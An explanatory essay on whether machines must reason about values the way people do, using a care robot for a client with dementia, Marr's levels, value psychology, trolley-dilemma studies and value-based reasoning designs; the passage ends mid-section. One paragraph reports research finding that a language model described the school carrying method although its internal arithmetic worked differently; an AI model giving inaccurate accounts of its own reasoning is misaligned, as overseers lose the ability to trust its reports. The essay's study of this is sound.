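# Must machines reason about values the way people do?

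## What it would mean for a machine to use the same process

Values-based behaviour is conduct that varies with what matters morally or personally in a situation, such as someone's safety, their freedom to run their own life, or honesty. Nurses and parents show it daily, and researchers in machine ethics hope machines can too. They study how artificial systems could take moral considerations into account. These systems include robots, decision software and language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text and then trained further to behave as their developers intend.

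People often assume that a machine could act on values, and deserve trust for it, only if it made decisions the way humans do. They assume this because humans are the only examples of values-based conduct that anyone knows well, and everyone knows it partly from the inside. When a neighbour returns a lost wallet, people infer what she believed and wanted by supposing that she thinks more or less as they do. Such guesses are often right, and over time trust grows out of them. If a machine reached its decisions by other means, these guesses would seem to have no basis.

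But "as human decisions do" can mean several things, and an argument that works for one meaning may fail for another.

### A client who wants to go for a walk

The Conversation's *How to make robots that we can trust* describes a system that cares for an old person with dementia. The person wants to go for a walk, but it is not safe for them to leave the house alone. The system could let them go, stop them, or inform someone. Safety perhaps overrides autonomy here, though the system could still tell a carer or relative, and privacy may limit whom it tells.

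It helps to imagine a human carer in this position before putting a robot there. It is late on a January afternoon. The carer knows that the pavement is icy and that her client lost his way twice last month. She knows that he has walked to the river every day for forty years and hates being kept in. She is uneasy about letting him out on the main road and about barring the door. She rings his daughter, who comes round and walks with him. A neighbour would have come sooner, but the client does not want the neighbours to know about his illness.

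A value here means a standard of what is worth protecting or promoting, such as safety, autonomy or privacy. It applies across many situations but rarely settles on its own what to do in any one of them. A norm is a rule of conduct that a group expects its members to keep. Norms often serve values, as the rule "no client goes out alone after dark" serves safety. A preference is an individual's ranking of options, such as a client's preference for walking by the river rather than in the garden. Nobody else needs to share it, although respect for his autonomy gives the carer a reason to take it seriously. A goal is a state of affairs that someone is trying to bring about, such as having the client home by supper. A machine can keep norms, satisfy preferences and reach goals without taking account of the values behind them. For example, a robot that has only the rule about going out after dark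 will keep the door shut even if the house catches fire one evening.

If a robot took the carer's place and also rang the daughter, one afternoon's evidence would show only that it behaved as the carer did. A technician might have set a timer that makes the robot ring her every day at four.

The robot shares the carer's *reasons* if its choice depends on the considerations that would justify the choice to a person, however the robot computes it. An observer can test for this by changing the considerations one at a time. If the ice is gone and an old friend is at the door, ready to go along, a robot that shares her reasons lets the client out, while the robot with the timer still rings the daughter.

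To share the carer's *steps*, a machine must go through the same sequence of operations, possibly in different hardware. She may have noticed the danger, then asked herself how much the walk meant to him, then looked for a way to have both, and finally considered whom she could tell. A machine might instead respond to all these considerations at once, by comparing the afternoon with thousands of earlier ones, and so share her reasons but not her steps.

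The *same mechanism*, the most demanding of the three, means the same physical or biological workings behind the decision, including the carer's unease if feeling plays a part in how she decides. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious, finds that the word "implementation" is used for three different things: a system's intrinsic causal structure, the functions of a living organism, and the coupling between an organism and its environment. A robot that moves around a house and reacts to what happens there has something like the coupling, but it has no living body to maintain. Anyone who requires the same mechanism therefore has to say which of these three things they include.

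A machine with the same mechanism as people would not automatically have the same reasons. A carer who rings the daughter because she wants to get back to her crossword has the same kind of brain as the conscientious carer, but a different reason for calling.

### Two ways to add

The vision scientist David Marr provided a standard way to distinguish between descriptions of an information-processing device. Marr (1982) held that understanding such a device completely requires describing it at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

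The top level is what the device computes and why. A cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't change the total, paying for them in two piles doesn't change it either, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr pointed out that these conditions together define addition mathematically. The middle level is how the device represents numbers and the algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, it uses to add them. With Arabic numerals, the usual procedure starts from the right-hand digits and carries when a column exceeds 9. The bottom level is the physical device.

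Marr stressed that the levels are only loosely connected. A child who adds column by column may be following the same algorithm as the register's wires and transistors. Marr also mentioned a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set. The computer plays noughts and crosses by the standard procedure that cannot lose. These examples illustrate what philosophers call *multiple realisability*, the thesis that different physical systems can produce the same mental or functional state.

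The child and the cash register follow the same steps through different mechanisms, but two systems can also get the same sums by following different steps. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports on the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, as it added 36 and 59 without writing out any working. One computation roughly estimated the total while another, running in parallel, worked out the last digit exactly. The model could combine the two results to reach 95 because only one number in the nineties ends in 5. Yet when someone asked how it had reached that answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do it "in its head" without such help.

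Language models sometimes use the school method when they write out their working. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) sorted 5,598 fragments of written working from 101 additions of four-digit and six-digit numbers. In some fragments, a model records a digit and carries a one, and in others it adds the carried one in the next column. A language model can therefore write out steps close to the child's, even if a different process inside it produces each digit.

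These studies are evidence about the steps a system follows, not about its physical mechanism. The distinction is easy to miss because AI researchers use Marr's terms a little differently. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies his scheme to AI and puts artificial neurons and the circuits they form at the bottom level, where Marr put wires and transistors. But an artificial neuron is itself a piece of computation, so finding one that behaves like a nerve cell would not show that the machine and the brain share any biology.

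*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the term "ascription fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a machine works the way people do because its results match theirs. Its example is Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. Many different internal processes can turn the same inputs into the same outputs, so a good match doesn't show which one the machine uses.

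Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe the opposite mistake, which they call mechanistic chauvinism: treating any substantive difference from the human strategy as proof that a machine lacks real competence, however well it performs. On their view, a model that had merely memorised an enormous table of sums could not add, because it could not work out a sum missing from the table, but a model with a general method could add even if no human had ever used that method. They accept that research has to begin by comparing machines with people, since people are the only undisputed case, but they reject making similarity to people a requirement for competence. If the definition of a competence includes its physical implementation in humans, it rules out every silicon machine before any experiment is done.

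Addition seems to be the same process whatever carries it out, but it is less clear whether this is true of morality. Davenport (2014) argues in *Moral Mechanisms* that if cognition is fundamentally computation, then a system made of other materials can be cognitively equivalent to a human, and non-humans can be moral agents. If instead something special about human biology means that only humans can be moral, then cognition is not computation. Davenport accepts the first view because he sees morality as what lets members of a group live well together, whatever they are made of. A critic can reject that account of morality. We can define addition without mentioning who does the adding, but it is much more controversial to claim that we can define a moral decision without mentioning someone who cares how it turns out.

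Marr's levels also have no separate level for reasons. The middle level covers steps and the bottom level covers mechanism. The closest thing to reasons is the "why" at the top level, but in the cash register example that "why" belongs to the designer. The machine does not check whether addition is a fair way to charge for groceries. Many machines with moral effects likewise rely on moral thinking that someone else did beforehand.

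### Moral machines that differ from people

Classifications in machine ethics already cover such cases. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* starts with ethical impact agents, whose actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them. Examples include a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the need to exploit children as riders. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples are aircraft devices that warn pilots when they are near the ground and cash machines, which must hand out the right amount. An alarm on the client's front door would also be an implicit ethical agent.

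Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information about many situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Full ethical agents can do this too, and they have consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts that are about something). Normal adult humans are the prime example of full ethical agents.

Moor recommended that robot ethics aim for explicit ethical agents and leave open the possibility of full ones. An explicit agent, in his terms, acts *from* ethics and not merely according to it, which comes close to sharing a person's reasons. He did not require it to follow the same steps as a person, and it might get its ethical knowledge from a large hand-written script, from training a neural network, or from a genetic algorithm, which breeds better programs from earlier ones. He also did not require it to have the same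 mechanism as a person. A chess program plays well without consciousness because it gets adequate information about the game and processes it well, and Moor saw no obvious reason why ethics should be different. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since the rules of chess define winning and nothing comparable defines treating the client well.

*Moral Machines*, by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, places machines on two scales, one for autonomy and one for sensitivity to ethically relevant facts. A machine has operational morality when its designers can foresee the situations it will meet and decide in advance what it should do. A lock that stays shut at night is an example. In more open surroundings, the machine has to detect what matters and choose accordingly. Wallach and Allen call this functional morality, the ability to assess and respond to moral considerations, and do not claim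 that it amounts to full human moral agency. In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, an interview about the book, Allen compares artificial moral agents with artificial sweeteners, which are not the same as sugar. He notes that some ethical theorists see the struggle between selfish inclination and duty as the central problem of moral agency, but that this view presupposes a psychology a machine may not have.

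The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, commenting on Allen's *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), wanted machines that respond to new and complex situations as a wise and virtuous person would. Such a person also regrets having to set aside one duty for a greater one, but Dancy thought machines could do without the regret as long as they picked the appropriate option. He also denied that wise people decide by following principles. Jurors can tell case by case whether someone was negligent, though there are no general criteria of negligence for them to apply. If he is right, requiring machines to go through the same steps as people is a problem, because nobody can write those steps down as a set of rules.

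### Three questions in one

Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, observes that critics of machine ethics do not always make clear what they are denying. They may mean that machines cannot be full moral agents or, more strongly, that machines cannot even have functional morality. The assumption that machines must decide the way people do is similarly ambiguous, because it gives a single answer to three questions.

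One question is whether the machine will behave rightly. The care robot would have to choose well in unforeseen situations as well as ordinary ones, but it need not choose exactly as this carer would. *Black Box Deployed* (2025), which proposes criteria for judging the moral conduct of language models, requires only that their outputs stay within the range of ethically defensible human responses.

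Another question is whether the machine is a moral agent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines moral agency as the capacity to act for moral reasons and to bear responsibility for one's actions. Behaving well is not enough to make something a moral agent, and the carer with the crossword is still one on the days when she neglects her client. If the client falls on the ice, people can blame the carer. With a robot, Moor suggested, they could find that it caused the harm and then repair or reprogram it, which is a much more limited kind of responsibility.

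The last question is whether anyone may trust the machine. The daughter can rely on a door lock to work without supposing that it has motives. On many accounts, trusting something also means expecting something of its motives, values or commitments. The article in The Conversation argues that for people to trust a system, it must work well and they must also have explanations of its decisions and some recourse when things go wrong. *Black Box Deployed* leaves open whether morally acceptable output could make a language model trustworthy without some assurance about how the model produces it. Moor added that competence does not settle who should decide. A robot might be able to choose someone's next meal well, but that person could still reasonably want to choose it herself.

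## How people get from values to action

A designer who wanted a care robot to make decisions as a human carer does would first need a description of how the carer makes them. Psychologists have studied this in two ways. Some ask people what they value and look for signs of those values in their behaviour. Others give people moral problems, often very odd ones, and record their answers, feelings or brain activity.

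### Ten values in a circle

Psychologists use Shalom Schwartz's account of values most. In *Understanding values*, he describes values as beliefs about desirable goals that stir emotion when something activates them. Each person ranks their values, and the ranking guides what they do because almost any act serves some values at the expense of others.

Schwartz distinguishes ten values, which he arranges in a circle with four regions. He thinks they are probably universal because they help people meet their biological needs, coordinate with one another and keep their groups alive. The acts in the table come from a longer list in Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*.

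| Region | Values | Acts that express them |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction, stimulation, partly hedonism | learning something for the joy of it; taking risks for the thrill |
| Self-enhancement | power, achievement, partly hedonism | working extra hard to impress a boss |
| Conservation | security, conformity, tradition | avoiding dark streets; paying the full fare when nobody would notice |
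| Self-transcendence | benevolence, universalism | nursing a sick friend; trying to understand an opponent's view |

Schwartz arranges values in a circle. Neighbouring values share a motive, so one act can serve both. Openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence. A man who takes his usual walk to the river despite the ice acts on self-direction, a form of openness to change. If he stayed in to be safe, he would act on security, a form of conservation. Schwartz holds that people pursue opposed values through different acts at different times. If the man's daughter walks with him, however, a single act seems to serve both values. Schwartz could reply that this is a trade-off, since the man still gets to the river but gives up going alone.

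Researchers mostly measure these priorities by questionnaire. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate values as guiding principles in their lives. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read descriptions of imaginary people and say how similar they are to each one. A revised version of this second questionnaire splits the ten values into nineteen, and *Measuring the refined theory of individual values* (2022) reports a test of it in 49 cultural groups. The revised questionnaire measured fifteen of the nineteen values reliably in the vast majority of groups, and the values fell into the predicted order around the circle.

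A person's general priorities may differ from what motivates them at a given moment. Skimina and colleagues call the general priority a value trait and the momentary one a value state. Seven times a day for a week, they asked 374 people what they had been doing in the past 15 minutes and how important nine values had been to them while they did it. Participants reported 9,416 acts. In the researchers' view, a benevolent person is especially sensitive to occasions that call for benevolence, but does not act benevolently on every occasion.

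People's values predict their behaviour only loosely. In *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022) describe the relations in earlier research as usually weak to moderate. Psychologists commonly call a correlation of 0.1 small and one of 0.3 medium. Even at 0.3, how much people prize a value accounts for only 9% of the variation in how they behave. Lee and colleagues found a stronger link among people who rank the value highly, but their study relied on self-reported behaviour.

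The link between values and behavior also depends on the value and the culture. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, found strong relations for stimulation and tradition but only marginal ones for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. They suspect that norms hide part of the effect. If everyone expects people to keep promises to their friends, those who care little about benevolence will keep them too. *Personal Values and Behavior*, a review of cross-cultural research, notes that people in some cultures rely more on their own inner attributes to guide their actions than people in others do.

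The same good deed can come from different values. *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours* (Joyal-Desmarais et al., 2024) cites research on volunteers, some of whom want to help people while others want to improve their career prospects. People also do harm for both selfish and unselfish reasons, such as to repair their pride after an insult or to protect somebody else. In the sample used in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, people who reported helping more tended to value power over others more, perhaps because helping raises a person's standing.

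### From the icy pavement to the phone call

Research on values bears mainly on people's reasons. It says much less about the steps between caring about safety and picking up the telephone.

The carer first has to notice that something is at stake. Schwartz says that people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions, and become aware of them mainly when the options favour different values they cherish. If the daughter had already been at the door in her coat, the carer might have waved the two of them off without thinking about autonomy. *How Do Values Affect Behavior?* groups the links between values and conduct under accessibility, interpretation and control. Roughly, the value has to come to mind, and the person has to see it as relevant to the situation, before she can use it to guide her behaviour.

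Clear cases and conflicts seem to draw on much the same parts of the brain. *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) pooled 50 brain-imaging papers, 22 on dilemmas and 28 on moral tasks without a dilemma, such as judging whether somebody did wrong. Both kinds of task engaged the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, and the temporoparietal junction, which helps people work out what others are thinking. Dilemmas engaged the temporoparietal junction more strongly. The simpler tasks relied more on areas that researchers connect with emotional valuation, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the front of the brain. These differences are tentative, because some cover tiny patches of brain and rest on a lenient statistical threshold, and because researchers usually ask people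 what they would do in a dilemma but often ask in the other tasks whether something was wrong.

The best-known evidence that emotion shapes moral judgement comes from two dilemmas about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In one, the only way to save them is to hit a switch that sends the trolley onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way is to push a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. Both actions would kill one person to save five, yet many people who would hit the switch would not push the stranger. *Moral Decision Making* traces Joshua Greene's theory of moral judgement back to this puzzle.

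Greene and colleagues (2001) scanned people's brains while they judged dozens of such cases. *TMS affects moral judgment, showing the role of DLPFC and TPJ* quotes their definition of a "personal" dilemma as one where the action could be expected to cause serious bodily harm to particular people and does more than deflect an existing threat onto them. Pushing the stranger fits this definition, but hitting the switch does not. Their first experiment had only 9 participants, and a follow-up in 2004 had 38. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas linked with emotion, and impersonal ones in areas linked with reasoning. Greene proposed a dual-process theory in which the thought of pushing someone triggers an emotional response that leads people to treat the act as forbidden whatever good it would do (a deontological judgement). In this theory, slower reasoning about the number of lives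 can override that response and lead to a utilitarian judgement, which is based on the total consequences.

If the theory is right, people with a damaged emotional alarm should be more willing to push. Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) compared six patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain with twelve healthy people and twelve patients with damage elsewhere. The six were much more willing to endorse harming someone at close quarters to save a larger number, but judged impersonal dilemmas much as the others did. Six patients is a very small sample, and the region also helps people work out what their options are worth, so the patients may have lost more than emotion. Fu and colleagues cite other patients with damage to this region who behaved irresponsibly although they could still state the moral norms. In people, at least, knowing a norm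 does not guarantee acting on it, though whether a machine would need feeling to act on a norm is a separate question.

The dilemmas themselves have also drawn criticism. Horne and Powell (2016), in *How Large Is the Role of Emotion in Judgments of Moral Dilemmas?*, noticed that all the personal dilemmas in Greene's set seemed to involve physical harm, compared with half of the impersonal ones, and that the personal dilemmas were more gruesome. Readers had to imagine smothering a baby in a personal dilemma and voting for a harmful environmental policy in an impersonal one. The gore, rather than the closeness of the act, may have upset them.

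Horne and Powell adapted eight pairs of dilemmas that differed in little except how close the person acting was to the victim. In one pair, a fire threatens a space station, and saving the crew means trapping an astronaut in a module that is about to lose its oxygen, either by pushing him back inside or by pressing a switch that shuts the door. Each of 616 people read one dilemma, rated their feelings before and after, and then judged the act on a six-point scale. People approved less of the close-up versions, which averaged 2.98 against 3.75, but the two versions stirred almost the same feelings. The correlation between anger or disgust and disapproval was only 0.11, and these feelings explained about 4% of the gap between pushing and switching. Horne and Powell acknowledge that such ratings miss any feelings people cannot report.

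Greene's other evidence has a mixed record. He had found that people took longer to approve of personal harm than to reject it, which fitted the idea that reasoning has to override an emotional reaction. McGuire and colleagues (2009) reanalysed the data and traced the pattern to a few dilemmas in which nearly everyone quickly rejected the harm. The judgements themselves have replicated much better. Bago and colleagues (2022) gave trolley problems to 27,502 people in 45 countries, and in every group of cultures people approved less of a killing that required the killer's own muscular force.

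Fiery Cushman explains the same judgements by contrasting two ways of assigning value, rather than by setting emotion against reason. In *Action, Outcome, and Value* (2013), he borrows both from reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn from reward and punishment.

One way attaches value directly to actions. After each experience, the learner adjusts the stored value of the action a little:

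new value = old value + learning rate × (result − old value)

Suppose a small child starts out giving hitting a value of 0, and each scolding counts as −10. With a learning rate of one half, each scolding moves the value halfway to −10, so it is −5 after one scolding and −7.5 after two. The value summarizes how hitting has turned out but doesn't record why. Later, the child can feel that hitting is bad without imagining anyone's pain.

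The other way attaches value to outcomes. The learner uses a model to predict what each action could lead to, multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. On the footbridge, this method favours pushing, because one death is less bad than five. The stored value of pushing people off high places counts against pushing. Feeling can play a part in both methods, since a person may dread an outcome as well as shrink from an act.

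*Simulating Murder* (Cushman et al., 2012) tested whether people are averse to violent acts themselves by asking volunteers to perform pretend violence, such as hitting an experimenter's fake leg with a hammer. The volunteers knew that nobody would get hurt, yet their blood vessels constricted more than when they watched somebody else do it or did something nonviolent that took similar effort. Thinking about outcomes can hardly explain this reaction.

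The carer probably uses both methods. Years of work may have left her with an aversion to barring doors, and she also pictures her client on the ice. Norms give her a third kind of guidance. She can follow the rule about going out after dark without having learned it from bad experiences or working out what would happen without it. When these conflict, she may deliberate if she has time. Horne and Powell note that time pressure and a second mental task seem to hinder utilitarian judgements, but they add that this shows only that deontological judgements come from something automatic, which need not be an emotion.

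Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy (2000) questioned about thirty students on stories about acts meant to seem offensive but harmless. In one, a brother and sister sleep together once, using contraception, and nothing bad comes of it. Most students condemned them. When an interviewer countered their reasons, many ran out of arguments but kept their verdict. Haidt concluded that moral judgement usually begins with a quick intuition, and that people then reason mainly to defend it.

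Royzman and colleagues (2015) doubted that the students lacked reasons. They found that many people did not believe the story's assurances that no harm would follow, so harm could still have been their reason. McHugh and colleagues (2017) again found people who admitted that they had no reason, although the number depended on how they measured it. So people's explanations are, at least sometimes, a poor guide to how they reached their judgements. Similarly, when Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one, its explanation was a poor guide to how it had done the addition.

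### Whose process, and on which day?

People get from values to action in more than one way, so a designer who wanted to copy "the human process" would have to choose one. The same carer may act on habit one day, follow a rule the next and agonise over a decision the day after. Her colleague may rank conformity above self-direction and never agonise. Even engineers who model a robot's architecture on human cognition have to decide how much weight to give each process, and people disagree about that.

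Normal people sometimes lock clients in because they are tired, and nobody wants a robot to copy that. So someone who wants machines to go through the same steps as people can't accept any of these processes just because some normal person uses it. They could instead require the process that people use when they judge well. But then they are choosing processes by a standard other than being human, most plausibly whether the process responds to the right considerations, which amounts to asking for the same reasons.

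Variation among people is less of a problem for those who think machines must use the same mechanism as people. Human hearts vary too, but cardiologists can still describe how the heart works. The regions that Fu and colleagues found in both kinds of moral task could be part of such a common mechanism. However, this kind of brain imaging shows where activity tends to occur across groups of people, not what a machine would need in place of those regions.

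### Limits that machines may not share

Even if people had only one process for getting from values to action, perhaps a machine should not copy it. *Decision Procedures for Artificial Moral Agents*, a short workshop paper, argues that the right decision procedure for an agent depends on what the agent can do. If so, some kinds of artificial moral agents should use different decision procedures from humans.

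What makes an act right is a separate question from how someone should choose it. R. M. Hare illustrated the difference in *Moral Thinking* (1981) with an imaginary archangel, which has superhuman knowledge, thinks instantly and has no bias in its own favour. The archangel can work out the best act afresh in every case. A person without these gifts who tried to do the same would often go wrong. He might run out of time, forget something important, or persuade himself that what suits him is best for everybody. Even if he accepts the archangel's account of what makes an act right, he does better to acquire good habits and firm principles and mostly stick to them.

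Several features of human decision-making look like remedies for such limits. A stored aversion saves the carer from imagining every possible accident, and a house rule saves her from arguing with herself at the end of a double shift. If a robot could recall every walk its client had taken and compare a thousand possible afternoons in a second, it might not need either. *Decision Procedures for Artificial Moral Agents* also draws consequences for the paradox of hedonism, the observation that people who aim directly at their own pleasure tend to get less of it than people who become absorbed in something else. The advice to aim at something else makes sense for people, but an agent without this quirk might do best to aim directly at its goal.

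The argument applies to machines only to the extent that their capacities differ from ours, and no actual machine has the unlimited powers of an archangel. A robot with ten options at each of six steps has a million possible sequences to compare. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, measured how long three ethical algorithms took in a simulated environment, to compare rule-based ethics with ethics based on consequences. They found that the computing resources needed depend closely on both the ethical theory and the design of the algorithm. So machines will need shortcuts too, though not necessarily the ones people use. A care robot might easily remember forty years of walks but lack the time to simulate how everybody on the street will behave.

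Human shortcuts may also contain moral knowledge that nobody has written down, so it would be rash to treat them as makeshifts. The carer's reluctance to bar a door may come from experience with dozens of clients who became frightened or stopped asking for things after being shut in. If the care home records falls but not humiliation, a robot that calculates from those records will underrate the harm of a locked door. Jonathan Dancy's jurors, who recognise negligence without general criteria for it, have knowledge of this kind.

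Peter Railton makes a similar point about Haidt's siblings in *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014). He compares them to a brother and sister who play Russian roulette once and come away unhurt. We would still say they did wrong, because they took a terrible risk. People who condemn the siblings in Haidt's story may likewise be responding to a risk that experience has taught them to recognise, even if they cannot explain it.

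Volunteers in *Simulating Murder* recoiled from hitting a leg that they knew was fake. An aversion learned in one setting can persist where the reason for it is absent, and people learn prejudices in the same way as they learn caution. A carer's reluctance to bar a door is therefore fallible evidence that barring it would be wrong, but a robot that ignored it would lose useful information. The robot could use this evidence without acquiring the reluctance itself, by learning from many cases in which experienced carers refused to bar a door, or by asking an experienced carer before barring one.

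## Machines that calculate with stated values

A robot has no upbringing and feels no fear, but it can still act on values that people give it. People specify what to protect and what takes priority, and the robot calculates what to do. Researchers' designs for such systems differ mainly in how much of the moral reasoning the designer does in advance and how much is left to the machine.

Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, defends an undemanding standard for all these machines. An agent, meaning any program or robot that chooses its own actions, counts as ethical if people would consider its behaviour ethical in a human being. Bench-Capon calls such agents weakly ethical. They follow rules or pursue goals that a designer picked for moral reasons, but they don't discover the rules themselves or follow them for the sake of morality. He thinks this is enough for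 practical purposes, because society needs ethical agents now and can build weakly ethical ones, while strongly ethical ones may be far off. The roboticist Alan Winfield seems willing to call such agents ethical without qualification. "Being programmed to behave ethically does not mean you are not ethical," he said in Elektor's *Professor Alan Winfield*.

To count as even weakly ethical by Bench-Capon's standard, a machine has to behave well across the situations it will meet, including some that its designer never thought of. The robot with the timer would soon fail this test. The standard does not require a machine to follow the same steps as a person or use the same mechanism.

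### Doors that stay shut

The simplest design removes forbidden actions. The designer draws a diagram of the situations that can arise and the actions that lead from one to the next, then deletes the actions that lead to bad situations. The machine chooses among the rest. In some online marketplaces, including an early one modelled on Barcelona's fish market, software traders can make only legal moves. A care robot built this way would be unable to open the front door after dark.

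Bench-Capon considers this quite adequate for small, closed systems, where the designer can foresee everything. In other systems, it can defeat its own purpose. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2016), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, imagine a park with bollards that keep vehicles out. The bollards protect the people in the park, but if one of them has a heart attack, the bollards also keep the ambulance out. A designer who foresees this can make an exception for ambulances, but nobody can list every exception in advance.

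A machine with fixed constraints does not follow a rule for a carer's reasons, because it behaves the same way when those reasons no longer apply. It can also provide little justification for its conduct. Bench-Capon points out that if the designer has deleted the forbidden actions, the machine may not even contain a record of the rules it follows.

### Adding up autonomy, safety and privacy

Suppose instead that the robot can open the door and is alone with the client when he asks for his walk. It can allow the walk, block it, or alert a carer who would go with him. Its programmers have scored each option from 0 to 1 on autonomy, safety and privacy. They have decided that autonomy and safety matter equally and privacy half as much, so the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The robot multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. All these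 numbers are invented.

| Option | Autonomy | Safety | Privacy | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the walk | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.68 |
| Block it | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| Alert a carer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 |

The robot alerts the carer. A rival company's robot follows a rule that discards any option with a safety score below 0.5, then picks the remaining option with the highest autonomy score. The rule discards allowing the walk, and alerting the carer scores 0.8 for autonomy while blocking the walk scores 0, so this robot alerts the carer too. An inspector who watched both robots on a hundred such afternoons would see no difference between them.

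One day the carer is across town and would arrive too late to be much help, so the safety score for alerting her falls to 0.45 and the weighted sum for that option falls to 0.58. The first robot now lets the client out alone onto the ice, because allowing the walk still scores 0.68. The second robot keeps him in, because only blocking the walk meets the minimum for safety. Two machines that agree in the tested cases can still act differently in a new one.

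Someone who has read the two formulas can work out where they diverge without putting a client at risk. The weighted sum stops favouring the alert when the alert's safety score drops below 0.7, while the rule favours it down to 0.5. Between those scores, a robot using the weighted sum opens the door and a robot using the rule calls for help.

A weighted sum lets a high score on one value offset a low score on another. With the carer across town, the first robot would open the door even if the walk had a safety score of zero, because autonomy and privacy alone bring the total for that option to 0.60. The rule prevents that, but it leaves out privacy, treats a safety score of 0.49 as no better than 0.01, and selects no option if they all fall below 0.5, as might happen in a house fire.

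Small changes in the weights can also change the decision. If the programmers had moved 0.05 from safety to privacy, allowing the walk would have scored higher even on the original afternoon, by 0.72 to 0.70. Few families could say whether privacy should have a weight of 0.20 or 0.25.

Real programs have worked in much the same way. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey, describes one based on Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism that calculates the utility of each option and chooses the option with the highest. Bench-Capon compares such agents to chess programs, which also need ways to score positions and search through what might happen next. He expects the agents to do well on problems as well defined as chess, but to misjudge cases where information is missing or other people are unpredictable.

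A designer may leave something out, even in chess. Bench-Capon imagines a program that can either take a draw or play on and lose if its opponent plays the best moves. It takes the draw. This is sensible unless it is playing for a team that needs a win, but its calculation doesn't take the team into account. Likewise, a care robot whose programmers never thought of companions will give a client's walk the same safety score even after an old friend turns up to walk with him.

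### Arguing instead of adding

Bench-Capon proposes a design that relies on arguments rather than totals. The designer supplies a diagram of possible actions and their results, labels each step with the values it promotes or demotes, and ranks the values. The program then generates an argument for every action that promotes a value and an objection to every action that demotes one. An objection defeats an argument unless the argument rests on a higher-ranking value. The machine acts on the arguments that survive.

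Suppose the robot considers ringing the neighbour, who could come sooner than anybody else. The argument for ringing is safety, and the objection is privacy, because the client doesn't want the neighbours to know about his illness. If safety ranks above privacy, the objection fails and the robot rings. If privacy ranks higher, the robot has to find another way to keep him safe.

The machine can also take in arguments its designer never supplied. If the client's daughter messages that she is already at the corner, the robot can add this as a reason not to bother the neighbour. That is why Bench-Capon recommends the method for situations too messy to map in advance. But the robot first has to decide whether to believe the message, and anyone who can give it arguments can also lie to it or threaten it.

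Such a machine can explain its actions in terms that people use with one another, for example that it rang the neighbour because it put the client's safety before his privacy. Bench-Capon thinks people will find this easier to assess than "I obeyed my rules" or "I maximised my expected utility". The explanation would also be accurate, because the machine's ranking of those values determined what it did. An argumentation program therefore comes closer to sharing a person's reasons than a set of bollards does, at least for the reasons its designer or informants have given it.

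The program's choice depends heavily on how the designer labels the actions. Bench-Capon and Modgil illustrate this with the fable of the ant, who works all summer, and the grasshopper, who sings and then begs for food in winter. If refusing her serves the ant's pleasure and feeding her saves her life, refusing looks indefensible. If refusing serves justice and feeding her serves mercy, a decent ant might refuse. But if the ant enjoyed the singing, the food is payment for it, and justice requires him to feed her. The program cannot determine which description is right. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest learning how a society ranks its values from its court decisions and stories, though they expect that more than one ranking will often fit.

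In *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, Morgan and Wyner examined 57 papers on this and related methods. The most common practical limitation was complexity, because comparing many possible outcomes on many values may take too long for a robot that has to act immediately. The next most common was that researchers had designed a system for only one application or had not tested it on realistic cases.

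### What fairness measures

A machine cannot use a ranking of fairness above privacy unless it can tell when something is fair. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) defines a value using a branching diagram, with the abstract value at the top, narrower versions of it below, and properties that a computer can check at the bottom.

The main example is uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks. A group of single parents who used it took fairness to mean a balance between the help people ask for and the help they offer. That definition didn't suit a community that supports older people, who mostly need help and may be unable to give any, so there fairness meant spreading the work evenly among the volunteers. The diagram can include both definitions, and each group can decide how much importance to give each one.

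To judge how well some conduct fits a value, the program multiplies the importance of each property by the degree to which the conduct satisfies it, and averages the results:

alignment = sum of (importance × satisfaction) ÷ number of properties

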